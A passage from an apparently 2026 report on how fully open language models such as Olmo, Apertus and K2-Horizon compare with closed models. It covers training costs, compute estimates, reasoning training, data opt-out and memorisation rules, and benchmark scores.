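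A likely date for the strict match is June 2023, when two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released OpenLLaMA-13B. They trained it on a public imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA and reported scores similar to those of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which Meta had found better than GPT-3 on most tests. That would put the lag behind GPT-3 at about three years. The evidence is indirect because it combines two comparisons, each made by a model's own developers.

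### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Seven years of attempts to match GPT-2 show how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Andrej Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 originally cost $43,000 to train, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. OpenAI did not publish the cost, so Karpathy worked it out from a 2019 Reddit thread and a public description of the model, but his figure is close to the $50,000 that the Brown students gave for their copy.

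In May 2024 Karpathy used llm.c, a compact training program, to train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024). Two months later he trained the largest GPT-2 in a day for $672. His next project, nanochat, drops the original GPT-2 design and aims only to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests.

| Date | Project | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 units | 168 | $43,000 |
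| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 chips | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat, first release | 8 H100 chips | 12 | $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 3.04 | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 1.65 | $40 |

The last time, 1.65 hours, comes from Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, which gives the cost as $48. At Karpathy's assumed rate of $24 an hour for the eight chips, the cost is $40. The total fall in cost is then about a thousandfold.

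The nanochat runs isolate the effect of better methods because they all use the same hardware at the same hourly price. Between October 2025 and March 2026, training time fell sevenfold, from 12 hours to 1.65. Some improvements were small. According to the record list that Mintlify reproduces, a slightly larger model with less precise arithmetic cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.91, and processing more text before each weight update cut it to 2.76.

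The split between hardware and other improvements is rougher for the whole period since 2019. At advertised top speeds, a dollar spent on H100 chips at nanochat's price buys about six times as many operations as a dollar spent on TPU v3 units did in 2019. That leaves well over a hundredfold for better methods, better training text and software that uses more of the chips' capacity. The two categories overlap because some methods depend on newer hardware. The less precise arithmetic, for example, is faster only on chips built to support it. Contributors also tune nanochat to one score, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

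These prices cover only the final training run. A forum user, StartledWatermelon, objected that Karpathy had left out the cost of his own time, and that salaries for the original GPT-2 must have cost at least ten times as much as the computing. Karpathy also knew from the start that the model would work, while OpenAI had to pay for the experiments that showed it would.

GPT-3 has also become cheaper to train, but most volunteers still can't afford it. Karpathy estimated in 2024 that training a 350-million-parameter version would cost about $2,000. The full model needs 500 times as much arithmetic, which implies about $1 million. The chip-hours used to train BLOOM would cost $1.8 million at the price Karpathy paid for the same type of chip. Both figures are for the old training method, and a group that wanted only to match GPT-3's scores could now train a far smaller model on more and better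 text.

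## Olmo and public funding in the United States

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, builds the best-known fully open American models. It publishes its Olmo models with their training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. By the end of 2025, Ai2 had openly reproduced the kind of reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1. In 2026, it switched on new computers from a $152 million project that the US government and NVIDIA jointly fund. But it also lost much of the team that had built Olmo that year.

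### Better models without more compute

The first Olmo models came out in early 2024. That May, Ai2 (2024) presented an improved 7-billion-parameter version as a step towards an "upcoming" model with 70 billion parameters. No Olmo of that size followed, and the largest has 32 billion. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the third.

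| Model | Release | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | November 2024 | 4.05 | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 13B | November 2024 | 5.6 | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | 6.6 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 7B | November 2025 | 6.05 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 5.8 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

By the usual formula, Olmo 3 32B took about 3.5 times as much compute as GPT-3 and about one-nineteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

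Olmo 3 32B needed slightly less compute than OLMo 2 32B, yet its base model scored 62 on Ai2's mathematics tests and 40 on its programming tests, compared with 54 and 21 for the earlier model. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the larger share of scientific, mathematical and programming text in the training data, which also made the model slightly worse at general knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, scored 65 in mathematics and 48 in programming.

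Olmo 3 32B scored 48 in mathematics after ordinary pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens. In the next stage, known as mid-training, Ai2 trained it on only 200 billion tokens of selected high-quality text, practice problems and worked solutions, and the score rose to 70. The model lost some of that gain when Ai2 trained it to handle long documents.

Training Olmo 3 took 56 days in all, including nine for post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. This excludes their earlier work developing the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 percent of a training effort. If that share applied to Olmo 3, the project would have used about $15 million of computing.

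A group that wants to repeat the training can skip most of the exploration, because Ai2 released the exact text it trained on, part of its Dolma 3 corpora, along with the 9-trillion-token pool it drew the pretraining text from. This data takes a lot of space to store, and Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, would roughly triple the institute's storage to almost two petabytes.

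Outsiders have used these materials mainly to study the models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints, which nobody could do for Qwen or DeepSeek models. The researchers showed that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is.

### One release, two lags

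OLMo 2 32B outperformed both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open-source LLMs*. Walsh and colleagues more cautiously call the OLMo 2 models "competitive" with the two. OLMo 2 32B came out 24 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and eight months after GPT-4o mini, which it released in July 2024.

The eight-month figure is misleading because GPT-4o mini was probably not the first closed model to reach its level. OpenAI sold it as a cheap model alongside better ones, and GPT-4 had been available since March 2023. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, told The Decoder that with "just a bit more progress" anyone could train a GPT-4-class model, which implies that OLMo 2 32B was not yet one. If OLMo 2 32B was stronger than GPT-4o mini but weaker than GPT-4, then GPT-4 had already passed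 GPT-4o mini's level in March 2023, and the lag at that level is also about 24 months.

This reasoning is rough, because a model can lead on one test and trail on another. But it makes two years a better estimate than eight months. At the time, Lambert estimated the gap between open and closed models at 18 months.

Olmo was particularly weak in post-training. Before post-training, OLMo 2 32B was level with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, but Gemma was better afterwards. This weakness soon became more serious because the closed companies' next advance came from post-training.

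### Rebuilding reasoning training

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months later and performed about as well on a set of abstract puzzles, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). DeepSeek published R1's weights and an outline of its training, which combined reinforcement learning with examples of good reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that DeepSeek gave few details of the training data.

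Within weeks, Hugging Face started Open-R1 and a group of researchers started OpenThoughts to try to fill in what was missing. Both began with distillation, which is easier than repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. The usual method, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these projects, was to collect mathematics and programming problems, have R1 write solutions, keep those that could be verified, and train a smaller model to imitate them. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that many of the problems came from public forums and competition sites.

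Distillation produced good small models, but it reproduced R1's answers rather than the process that taught R1 to reason. Researchers who tried reinforcement learning usually started from open-weight models whose pretraining data were secret, which made their results hard to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding a model for the wrong things improved its scores as much as rewarding correct answers. That can happen if the model has already seen the test questions, and outsiders cannot check whether it has without the training data.

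Ai2 was well placed to develop reasoning models early. In autumn 2024, before R1 came out, it had used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method it named, to post-train Meta's Llama models in its Tülu 3 project. But Ai2 was "too slow to react to reasoning models", Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. It had planned to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 but released it in November, partly because it got the chance to train a bigger model.

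Ai2 turned the 32-billion-parameter base model into a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in three stages.

For the first stage, which trained the model by imitation, Ai2 assembled about 2.25 million questions with worked answers. Roughly two-fifths of the questions came from OpenThoughts. R1 and QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, generated most of the reasoning. For many programming problems, Ai2 used tests generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to discard wrong answers.

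In the second stage, Ai2 trained Olmo to prefer good reasoning to bad. By this point, imitating Qwen 3 32B, a stronger reasoning model, made Olmo worse. Ai2 instead paired each of Qwen 3 32B's answers with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained Olmo to favour the better answer. Olmo's scores rose again after training on 200,000 of these pairs.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on about 100,000 problems. Ai2 adapted a method that DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer receives a reward. For mathematics, a program compares the final result with a known solution and awards 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. For programming, it runs the code against tests, and for instructions such as a word limit, it checks whether the answer complies. Open-ended conversation has no correct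 answer, so another language model scores the responses.

The training program then works out how much better or worse each answer is than the average for that problem:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and G is the number of answers. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing, so Ai2's program drops the problem and finds another.

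Ai2 also removed a step that gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. The original method divides Aᵢ by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 when half the answers are right but about 0.33 when one in eight or seven in eight are right. Dividing by it doubles Aᵢ in the first case and triples it in the second.

Olmo had most of its reasoning ability after the first stage, imitation. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 66 percent after that stage, 71 after the second and 73 after reinforcement learning. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 78. Its scores were still rising when Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they ran out of compute.

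Olmo is fully open, but in the imitation stage it learned from reasoning written mostly by Chinese companies' open-weight models, so Ai2 did not have to discover how to produce that reasoning. Anyone repeating the training can download the examples and does not need those models, but cannot inspect the data the models were trained on. Ai2 also released smaller models, called Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Researchers can use them to study reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, but they have only 7 billion parameters.

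### Which models Olmo 3 Think matched

Olmo 3 Think came out on 20 November 2025, 14 months after o1-preview and ten months after R1. These intervals measure how long it took to rebuild the method in the open, not how long it took to match either model's capability. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo only with other downloadable models, and the "R1" in their results is a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from the 671-billion-parameter original. Their results therefore don't establish whether Olmo matched o1 or the full R1.

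The fairest comparison is with Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025. It has the same number of parameters as Olmo, and Ai2 tested both the same way. All scores below are percentages.

| Test | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 32B | R1 distilled, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 | 23.8 |
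| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 | 69.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 61.8 |

Olmo caught up with Qwen 3 32B in competition mathematics after seven months, but it still trailed in programming, logic and science after extra training in December 2025. The science gap of about ten points is too large to be chance, since scores on that test typically vary by about 1.5 points between runs. Olmo's biggest lead is on IFBench, but Ai2 created that test and trained Olmo on similar instructions.

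The 7-billion-parameter Olmo is weaker than Qwen 3 on knowledge tests, perhaps because Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about six times as many tokens. Ettinger and colleagues suggest another reason: Alibaba distilled its small Qwen 3 models from its largest one. Ai2 had no larger Olmo to distill from.

Ai2 improved on its previous model by much more than any of these gaps. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.9 percent on AIME 2025, and eight months later its successor, with the same number of parameters and slightly less pretraining, scored 72.5 percent. An open group can catch up quickly when it lacks only a training method that someone else has described and a stronger open-weight model can supply the training examples.

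That advantage may not last. Lambert, writing for Interconnects in 2026, thinks open groups are about as far behind in post-training as they have ever been, and are falling further behind as other companies move on to training models for long tasks that use tools.

### Public money for computers

In 2025 NVIDIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, awarded Ai2 $152 million for a five-year project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). NVIDIA's share is $77 million and the NSF's is about $75 million. The universities of Washington, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Hawaiʻi at Hilo are partners.

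The first computers, which use NVIDIA's B300 chips, began work in May 2026. They are for training and testing fully open models, including ones that handle images and video, and for developing models with the scientists who will use them. Ai2 wants other researchers to build on each training run, so that everyone can use the exploratory work that companies normally keep private. In its announcement, Ai2 does not give the number of chips, and it describes the cluster as a way to use capacity well rather than to compete on scale.

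OMAI's $152 million budget is large for an open project but small for a frontier company. It would pay for about 55 training runs at the price of Olmo 3's. Combined into one run, they would use roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The new chips should do more work per dollar than the H100s in that calculation, but the budget also has to cover five years of experiments and other costs.

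Olmo Hybrid, one of the project's early results, is a language model that replaces some of the usual attention layers with recurrent ones, which need less memory for long texts. In some cases it matched earlier models with about half the training data. Such a saving helps an open group keep pace more than a larger grant would, though closed companies can also copy the published design.

### Ai2 loses the Olmo team

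Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, resigned in March 2026. He wanted to work on the largest models, but the board doubted that philanthropic money was best spent trying to keep up with companies that spend billions. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He also said that Ai2 would continue Olmo and that its 2026 programmes were fully funded.

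Farhadi soon joined Microsoft, as did Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led Olmo and helped lead OMAI. By May, at least ten former Ai2 employees were there, including what GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* calls the core of the Olmo effort. The ten included the first four people on the OLMo 2 paper's author list and six of Olmo 3's 30 core contributors. Lambert left separately. Ai2 told GeekWire it had seen "a small number of departures" and that its mission was unchanged.

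Money was probably part of the reason. Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions, is replacing its annual grant with funding for individual proposals. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that people familiar with the change expected the foundation to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The foundation said that Ai2's work and mission remained the same, and that the foundation was still developing its own plans.

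The departures left it unclear whether Ai2 would keep training models from scratch. Its statements suggested that it would continue pretraining while broadening its work. In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published on 1 May, interim chief executive Peter Clark said open models "remain fundamental" and listed AI for scientific discovery, robotics and environmental work among the institute's other priorities. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team who had returned to lead its research, included "scaled pretraining" in the work ahead. In August, Ai2 said it was preparing multimodal models, agents that use tools, and models for scientists, but it did not announce a successor to Olmo 3 32B.

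On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small language models that it had pretrained from scratch. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and Ai2 trained them on up to 5.27 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training the largest took about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thirteenth of the compute used to train Olmo 3 32B.

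Ai2 designed Olmicro, a set of models in five sizes, for studying how models learn. It follows Pythia, a similar set from 2023 whose largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU. Ai2 trained all five sizes with the same recipe and published 1,707 checkpoints, so researchers can see when an ability appears or restart training from any checkpoint with a different method. The scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that a group could test ideas cheaply on small models before paying for a larger run.

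Olmicro 2.7B was trained on less than half as many tokens as Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B but scored almost the same on Ai2's tests, averaging 56.5 against 56.7. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one server with eight B300 chips, and pretraining the largest takes a week on 16 such servers. A university could afford to train the smallest and perhaps the largest.

Olmicro was the first of four Ai2 releases in one week. According to Ai2, the others were a research agent, a web-browsing agent and a multimodal model. The research agent, DR Tulu 2, has 4 billion parameters, and Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* calls it fully open. So Ai2 still trains from scratch and publishes everything, but its 2026 language models do little to shorten the lag behind the frontier.

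### Genesis Open Models

A second US government programme may produce larger models. In 2026 the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, part of a wider effort to speed up American science with AI. Its first model, Genesis-Science-1, comes from a partnership with Arcee AI, an American company whose largest model has 400 billion parameters. The department runs 17 national laboratories and some of the country's biggest supercomputers.

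The initiative asks universities, laboratories and companies to contribute scientific text, code, practice tasks and tests. The first deadlines were 14 August 2026 for pretraining material and 25 August for post-training material, with further rounds planned every three months. These contributions could supply the kind of expert tasks that open groups otherwise struggle to obtain.

They could also make the models harder to reproduce. The department names reproducibility among the initiative's principles, but it promises only open weights. Each contributor decides how others may handle its material, so some of the training data may stay private. The department plans a technical report, and it could still publish the code and describe the private data in enough detail to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Unless the department also releases the data, Genesis-Science-1 will be open-weight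 but not fully open.

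## Apertus, a Swiss model trained on a public supercomputer

Switzerland trained its open model on a supercomputer it already owned. The technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) to build Apertus, a fully open model that comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They released version 1.0 in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026.

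The team also adopted unusually strict data rules. It excluded websites that had opted out of AI training, even when it had copies from before the opt-out. Apertus therefore helps show whether a public group can honour such requests and still build a capable model. The 70B model trails its best rivals in mathematics, programming and science, but the evidence suggests this is due more to how the team trained it than to the text it excluded.

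### Several months on Alps

CSCS's supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips and ranked among the world's ten most powerful when the team trained Apertus 1.0. CSCS granted the project time on it. Training the 70B model was the largest job Alps had run. It used 2,048 chips at first and later 4,096, or 19 and then 38 percent of the machine, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

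Training the 70B model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times as much as Olmo 3 32B. The run used about six million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. It would cost $12 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run on 4,096 chips would take 90 days and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which CSCS gets from hydropower.

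Alps needed considerable work before it could train a model of this size reliably. Training speed fluctuated until engineers moved the data to faster storage and switched off a faulty feature of NVIDIA's driver. They also patched a Linux bug that was crashing machines. Late in the run, the team tried a less precise number format that made training 26 percent faster. After about 300 billion tokens, the model's prediction error jumped, so they switched back.

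The team took its text from public collections, mostly of filtered web pages, and increased the share of mathematics and code as training went on. The text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it was not in English.

The Swiss team also changed the standard training method and part of the network's design. To test these changes, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the first 80 billion tokens of the training text for Ai2's OLMo 2, in the same order. Their model reached OLMo 2's prediction error with 30 percent fewer tokens.

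Both sizes of Apertus 1.0 came out under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, according to Swisscom (2025). The team also published the training code, intermediate checkpoints and scripts that rebuild the training data from public sources.

### The data rules

**Opt-outs.** Website owners can list the pages that automated crawlers should avoid in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in place on the day of the crawl. The Apertus team instead collected the January 2025 versions from the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the tokens in other languages. If the team could not find a site's robots.txt file, it treated the site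 as usable.

**Personal information.** A program replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. It kept the surrounding text, so this step removed very little text. It did not look for names or home addresses. The team skipped this step for mathematics and code, where harmless strings often look like personal data.

The only code the team used had permissive licences, and it filtered its post-training data by licence too. Most web pages carry no such licence, so for ordinary web text the team relied mainly on the opt-out rule.

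In nine languages, the Apertus team removed the 5 percent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. It exempted some collections that other filters had already narrowed, such as educational pages.

**Memorisation.** The team wanted to stop Apertus from reciting its training text word for word, so it used a method called Goldfish loss. Ordinary pretraining counts the model's prediction of every token, but Goldfish loss skips about one in 50:

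Loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the correct token xᵢ, Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. The 50 tokens before each position determine whether to skip it, so training skips the same tokens every time a passage recurs. The model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage, so when generating the passage it has to guess them, and its output usually diverges from the original.

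To test whether Apertus reproduces its training text, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. It then gave the finished model the start of each passage and compared the continuation with the original. The overlap was about the same as for books the team had not planted.

The method failed on 22 of 10,672 passages, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many websites reproduce these texts with slightly different line breaks or spacing. A single extra line break changes which tokens the method drops, so the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. The method could fail in the same way on popular copyrighted texts, such as song lyrics.

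### What version 1.5 added

CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July, and the technical report followed in October. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the team continued training the 1.0 models, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. This added about an eighth to the 70B model's original compute.

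Much of the new material was images and sound, which the team converted into tokens. A separate program divides each image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and replaces each square with one of 131,072 codes, so a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens. A minute of audio becomes 2,400 tokens. Apertus can therefore process images and speech much as it processes text, though it replies only in text. It can also handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before.

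Apertus 1.5 also has a thinking mode that users can switch on to make it work as a reasoning model. To train this mode, the team first had an 8B model try selected problems eight times each without reasoning. When all eight attempts at a problem failed, the team added a worked solution to the training data. Many of these solutions came from open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, so Apertus, like Olmo, learned to reason partly from Chinese companies' models. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the mode further.

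### How Apertus compares with other models

The table gives percentage scores that Xu and colleagues measured with thinking switched off. Olmo 3.1 and K2-V2, an earlier model from Abu Dhabi, are fully open. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 are open-weight.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
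| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 96.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (questions about Switzerland) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 74.3 |

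Apertus 1.5 70B improved on its predecessor on every test here but still trailed Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released 19 months earlier. Llama scored higher on 17 of the 19 benchmarks in the full comparison, so Apertus is more than 19 months behind an open-weight model of its own size. Fully open models as a group have done better, since K2-V2 matches Llama's general knowledge.

The 8B model compares better with its rivals. It beat the other fully open models of its size on most knowledge tests, and it beat every model in the comparison, including Qwen3.5 9B, at following instructions. But it scored 41 percent on MATH, against 59 percent for Olmo 3 7B. On image tasks, it did best on documents and charts, while specialised vision models remained ahead on perception.

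Thinking mode raised the 8B model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 8 to 24 percent and the 70B model's from 7 to 22 percent. Both remained well below Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 79 percent in the same comparison.

Xu and colleagues think two decisions explain why the 70B model was only slightly better than the 8B with images and sound. They cut its extra training to half the planned length to free chips for the next Apertus. They also think the 70B model learned too slowly from the start because the original team set its learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the weights) too low. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had suspected this in 2025 and said their tight schedule left no time to test other settings at full size.

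Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was also short. The 8B model's scores were still rising when the team stopped, and the 70B model had fewer than half as many training steps. Version 1.0 had no such training, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues link to its weak mathematics and programming.

### Did the data rules hold Apertus back?

The rules Apertus follows probably did not limit it much in mathematics and programming. Version 1.5 followed the same rules as 1.0, yet the 70B model's score on MATH nearly doubled and its programming score rose by 24 points. Most of version 1.0's weakness in these subjects therefore came from its training data mix and methods, which the team could change without relaxing the rules.

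Goldfish loss also seems to do little to slow learning. The team used it in the test on OLMo 2's data, and their model still learned faster than Ai2's. The team's other improvements could have offset a small slowdown, but not a large one.

It is harder to judge how much the opt-outs hurt the model. Apertus did not run short of text, since the first stage of training needed 5 trillion tokens and about 8.6 trillion were available. But 8 percent of the tokens could hold much more than 8 percent of the useful facts if well-edited sites opt out more often than others. A direct test would require training a second 70B model without the rules, which would take another six million chip-hours. Some of the same researchers studied the effect of opt-outs separately.

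Apertus 1.5 70B scores lower than Olmo 3.1 32B on MMLU, a test of knowledge, despite using about seven times the pretraining compute. The websites missing from its training data could explain part of this gap, as could its low learning rate or the large share of training that went to languages other than English. The claim that the rules reduce performance only slightly is therefore well supported for mathematics and code but unproven for factual knowledge in English.

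*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that some early users called Apertus "unusable". Such complaints are evidence that the model is weak, but they don't show why.

The rules may also seem to reduce performance only slightly because they cover the text the team trained Apertus on, but not the text used to train the models that wrote some of it. If Kimi or Qwen were trained on websites that had opted out, Apertus could have benefited from those sites indirectly.

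The effect of honouring opt-outs is also small because developers assume that owners who have not opted out have given permission. For one large collection of web pages with images, the opt-out rule removed about 2 percent of the material. Xu and colleagues calculated that keeping only sites whose robots.txt files they had on record would have removed 96 percent. The small effect of honouring opt-outs therefore does not show that requiring every owner's consent would also have a small effect.

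### Languages, law and training engineers

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leads, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about AI that organisations can trust and build on.

Apertus's clearest success is in Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages. Bilingual annotators rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. Apertus 1.5 8B scored 77 out of 100, up from 52 for version 1.0. Much of that improvement came from extra post-training on Romansh. EuroLLM 22B, a larger European model, scored under 4, and Ministral 3 8B scored zero. The annotators came from the team and its professional contacts, but their preferences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

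Apertus covers many languages but is not the best multilingual model. On the 12 multilingual and cultural tests in Xu and colleagues' table, the 8B model trails Qwen3.5 9B by an average of about six points, and on Global-MMLU it trails by 15. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the gap on such tests as only two or three points, compared with 13 on English knowledge. The 8B model also got worse in some languages between versions. Its score for translating English into Serbian in Cyrillic fell from 55 to 8, perhaps because it began to answer in Latin letters.

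Apertus seems more unusual for its legal caution. The team designed it to meet the data provisions of the EU's AI Act and published a summary of its training data for version 1.5. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the form of this summary 87 out of 100 for transparency, but its general information only 48 for clarity. These scores rate the documentation and cannot establish that the training was lawful. Despite the opt-out rule, text from a site that opted out after January 2025 may still influence version 1.5, because the team built it on the weights of version 1.0.

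The project has also given many people experience that few outside large companies can get. The core team had 17 people for version 1.0 and 23 for version 1.5, and only six people were in both. The three project leads stayed the same. This turnover spreads the skills more widely, but it may make mistakes more likely. The team had to throw away its first attempt at training the 8B model for version 1.5, partly because the data was stored in various people's personal folders and the launch scripts left out much of the English text, mathematics and code.

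Oleg Lavrovsky, a member of the Apertus 1.5 team, told Swissinfo that Apertus had at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions, including one for Southeast Asian languages by Singapore's SEA-LION project. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

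## K2-Horizon, six fully open models from Abu Dhabi

Olmo and Apertus learned to reason partly from text generated by other organisations' models. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi went much further with K2-Horizon, a family of six language models released on 3 September 2026. Models generated almost half of its pretraining text. The largest K2-Horizon model matched a level that closed models had first reached about six months earlier. IFM promised to publish everything needed to rebuild the family, but it released the training data later than the weights.

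### The institute and its earlier models

IFM belongs to Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which launched it in May 2025. IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to tbreak. Its models continue the work of LLM360, a programme that publishes training code, data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished weights.

In December 2025, IFM released K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters. MBZUAI's *K2-V2* presented the model as the only fully open-source alternative to Chinese models, although Olmo 3 and Apertus were already out. K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2, followed in January 2026. MBZUAI (2026) announced it with the technology company G42 and the chipmaker Cerebras, and called it a milestone for the United Arab Emirates' "technological sovereignty".

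The models are therefore part of a national project. How much the state spends on them is unclear, but their computing needs are easier to estimate.

### Six models and their compute

IFM described the family in a November paper, the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026). The paper's account of the cluster says that each server has eight NVIDIA H200 chips, but not how many servers IFM used. Its parameter and token counts give these estimates by the usual formula:

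| Model | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 5.0 | 2.7 × 10²² |
| 3.7B | 21.9 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 7B | 21.9 | 9.1 × 10²³ |
| 32B | 21.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 36B-A4B | 21.9 | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| 375B-A23B | 15.1 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

Pretraining all six models took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter more than the 70B Apertus alone. The largest model took only half as much compute as the 32B model because it is a mixture of experts.

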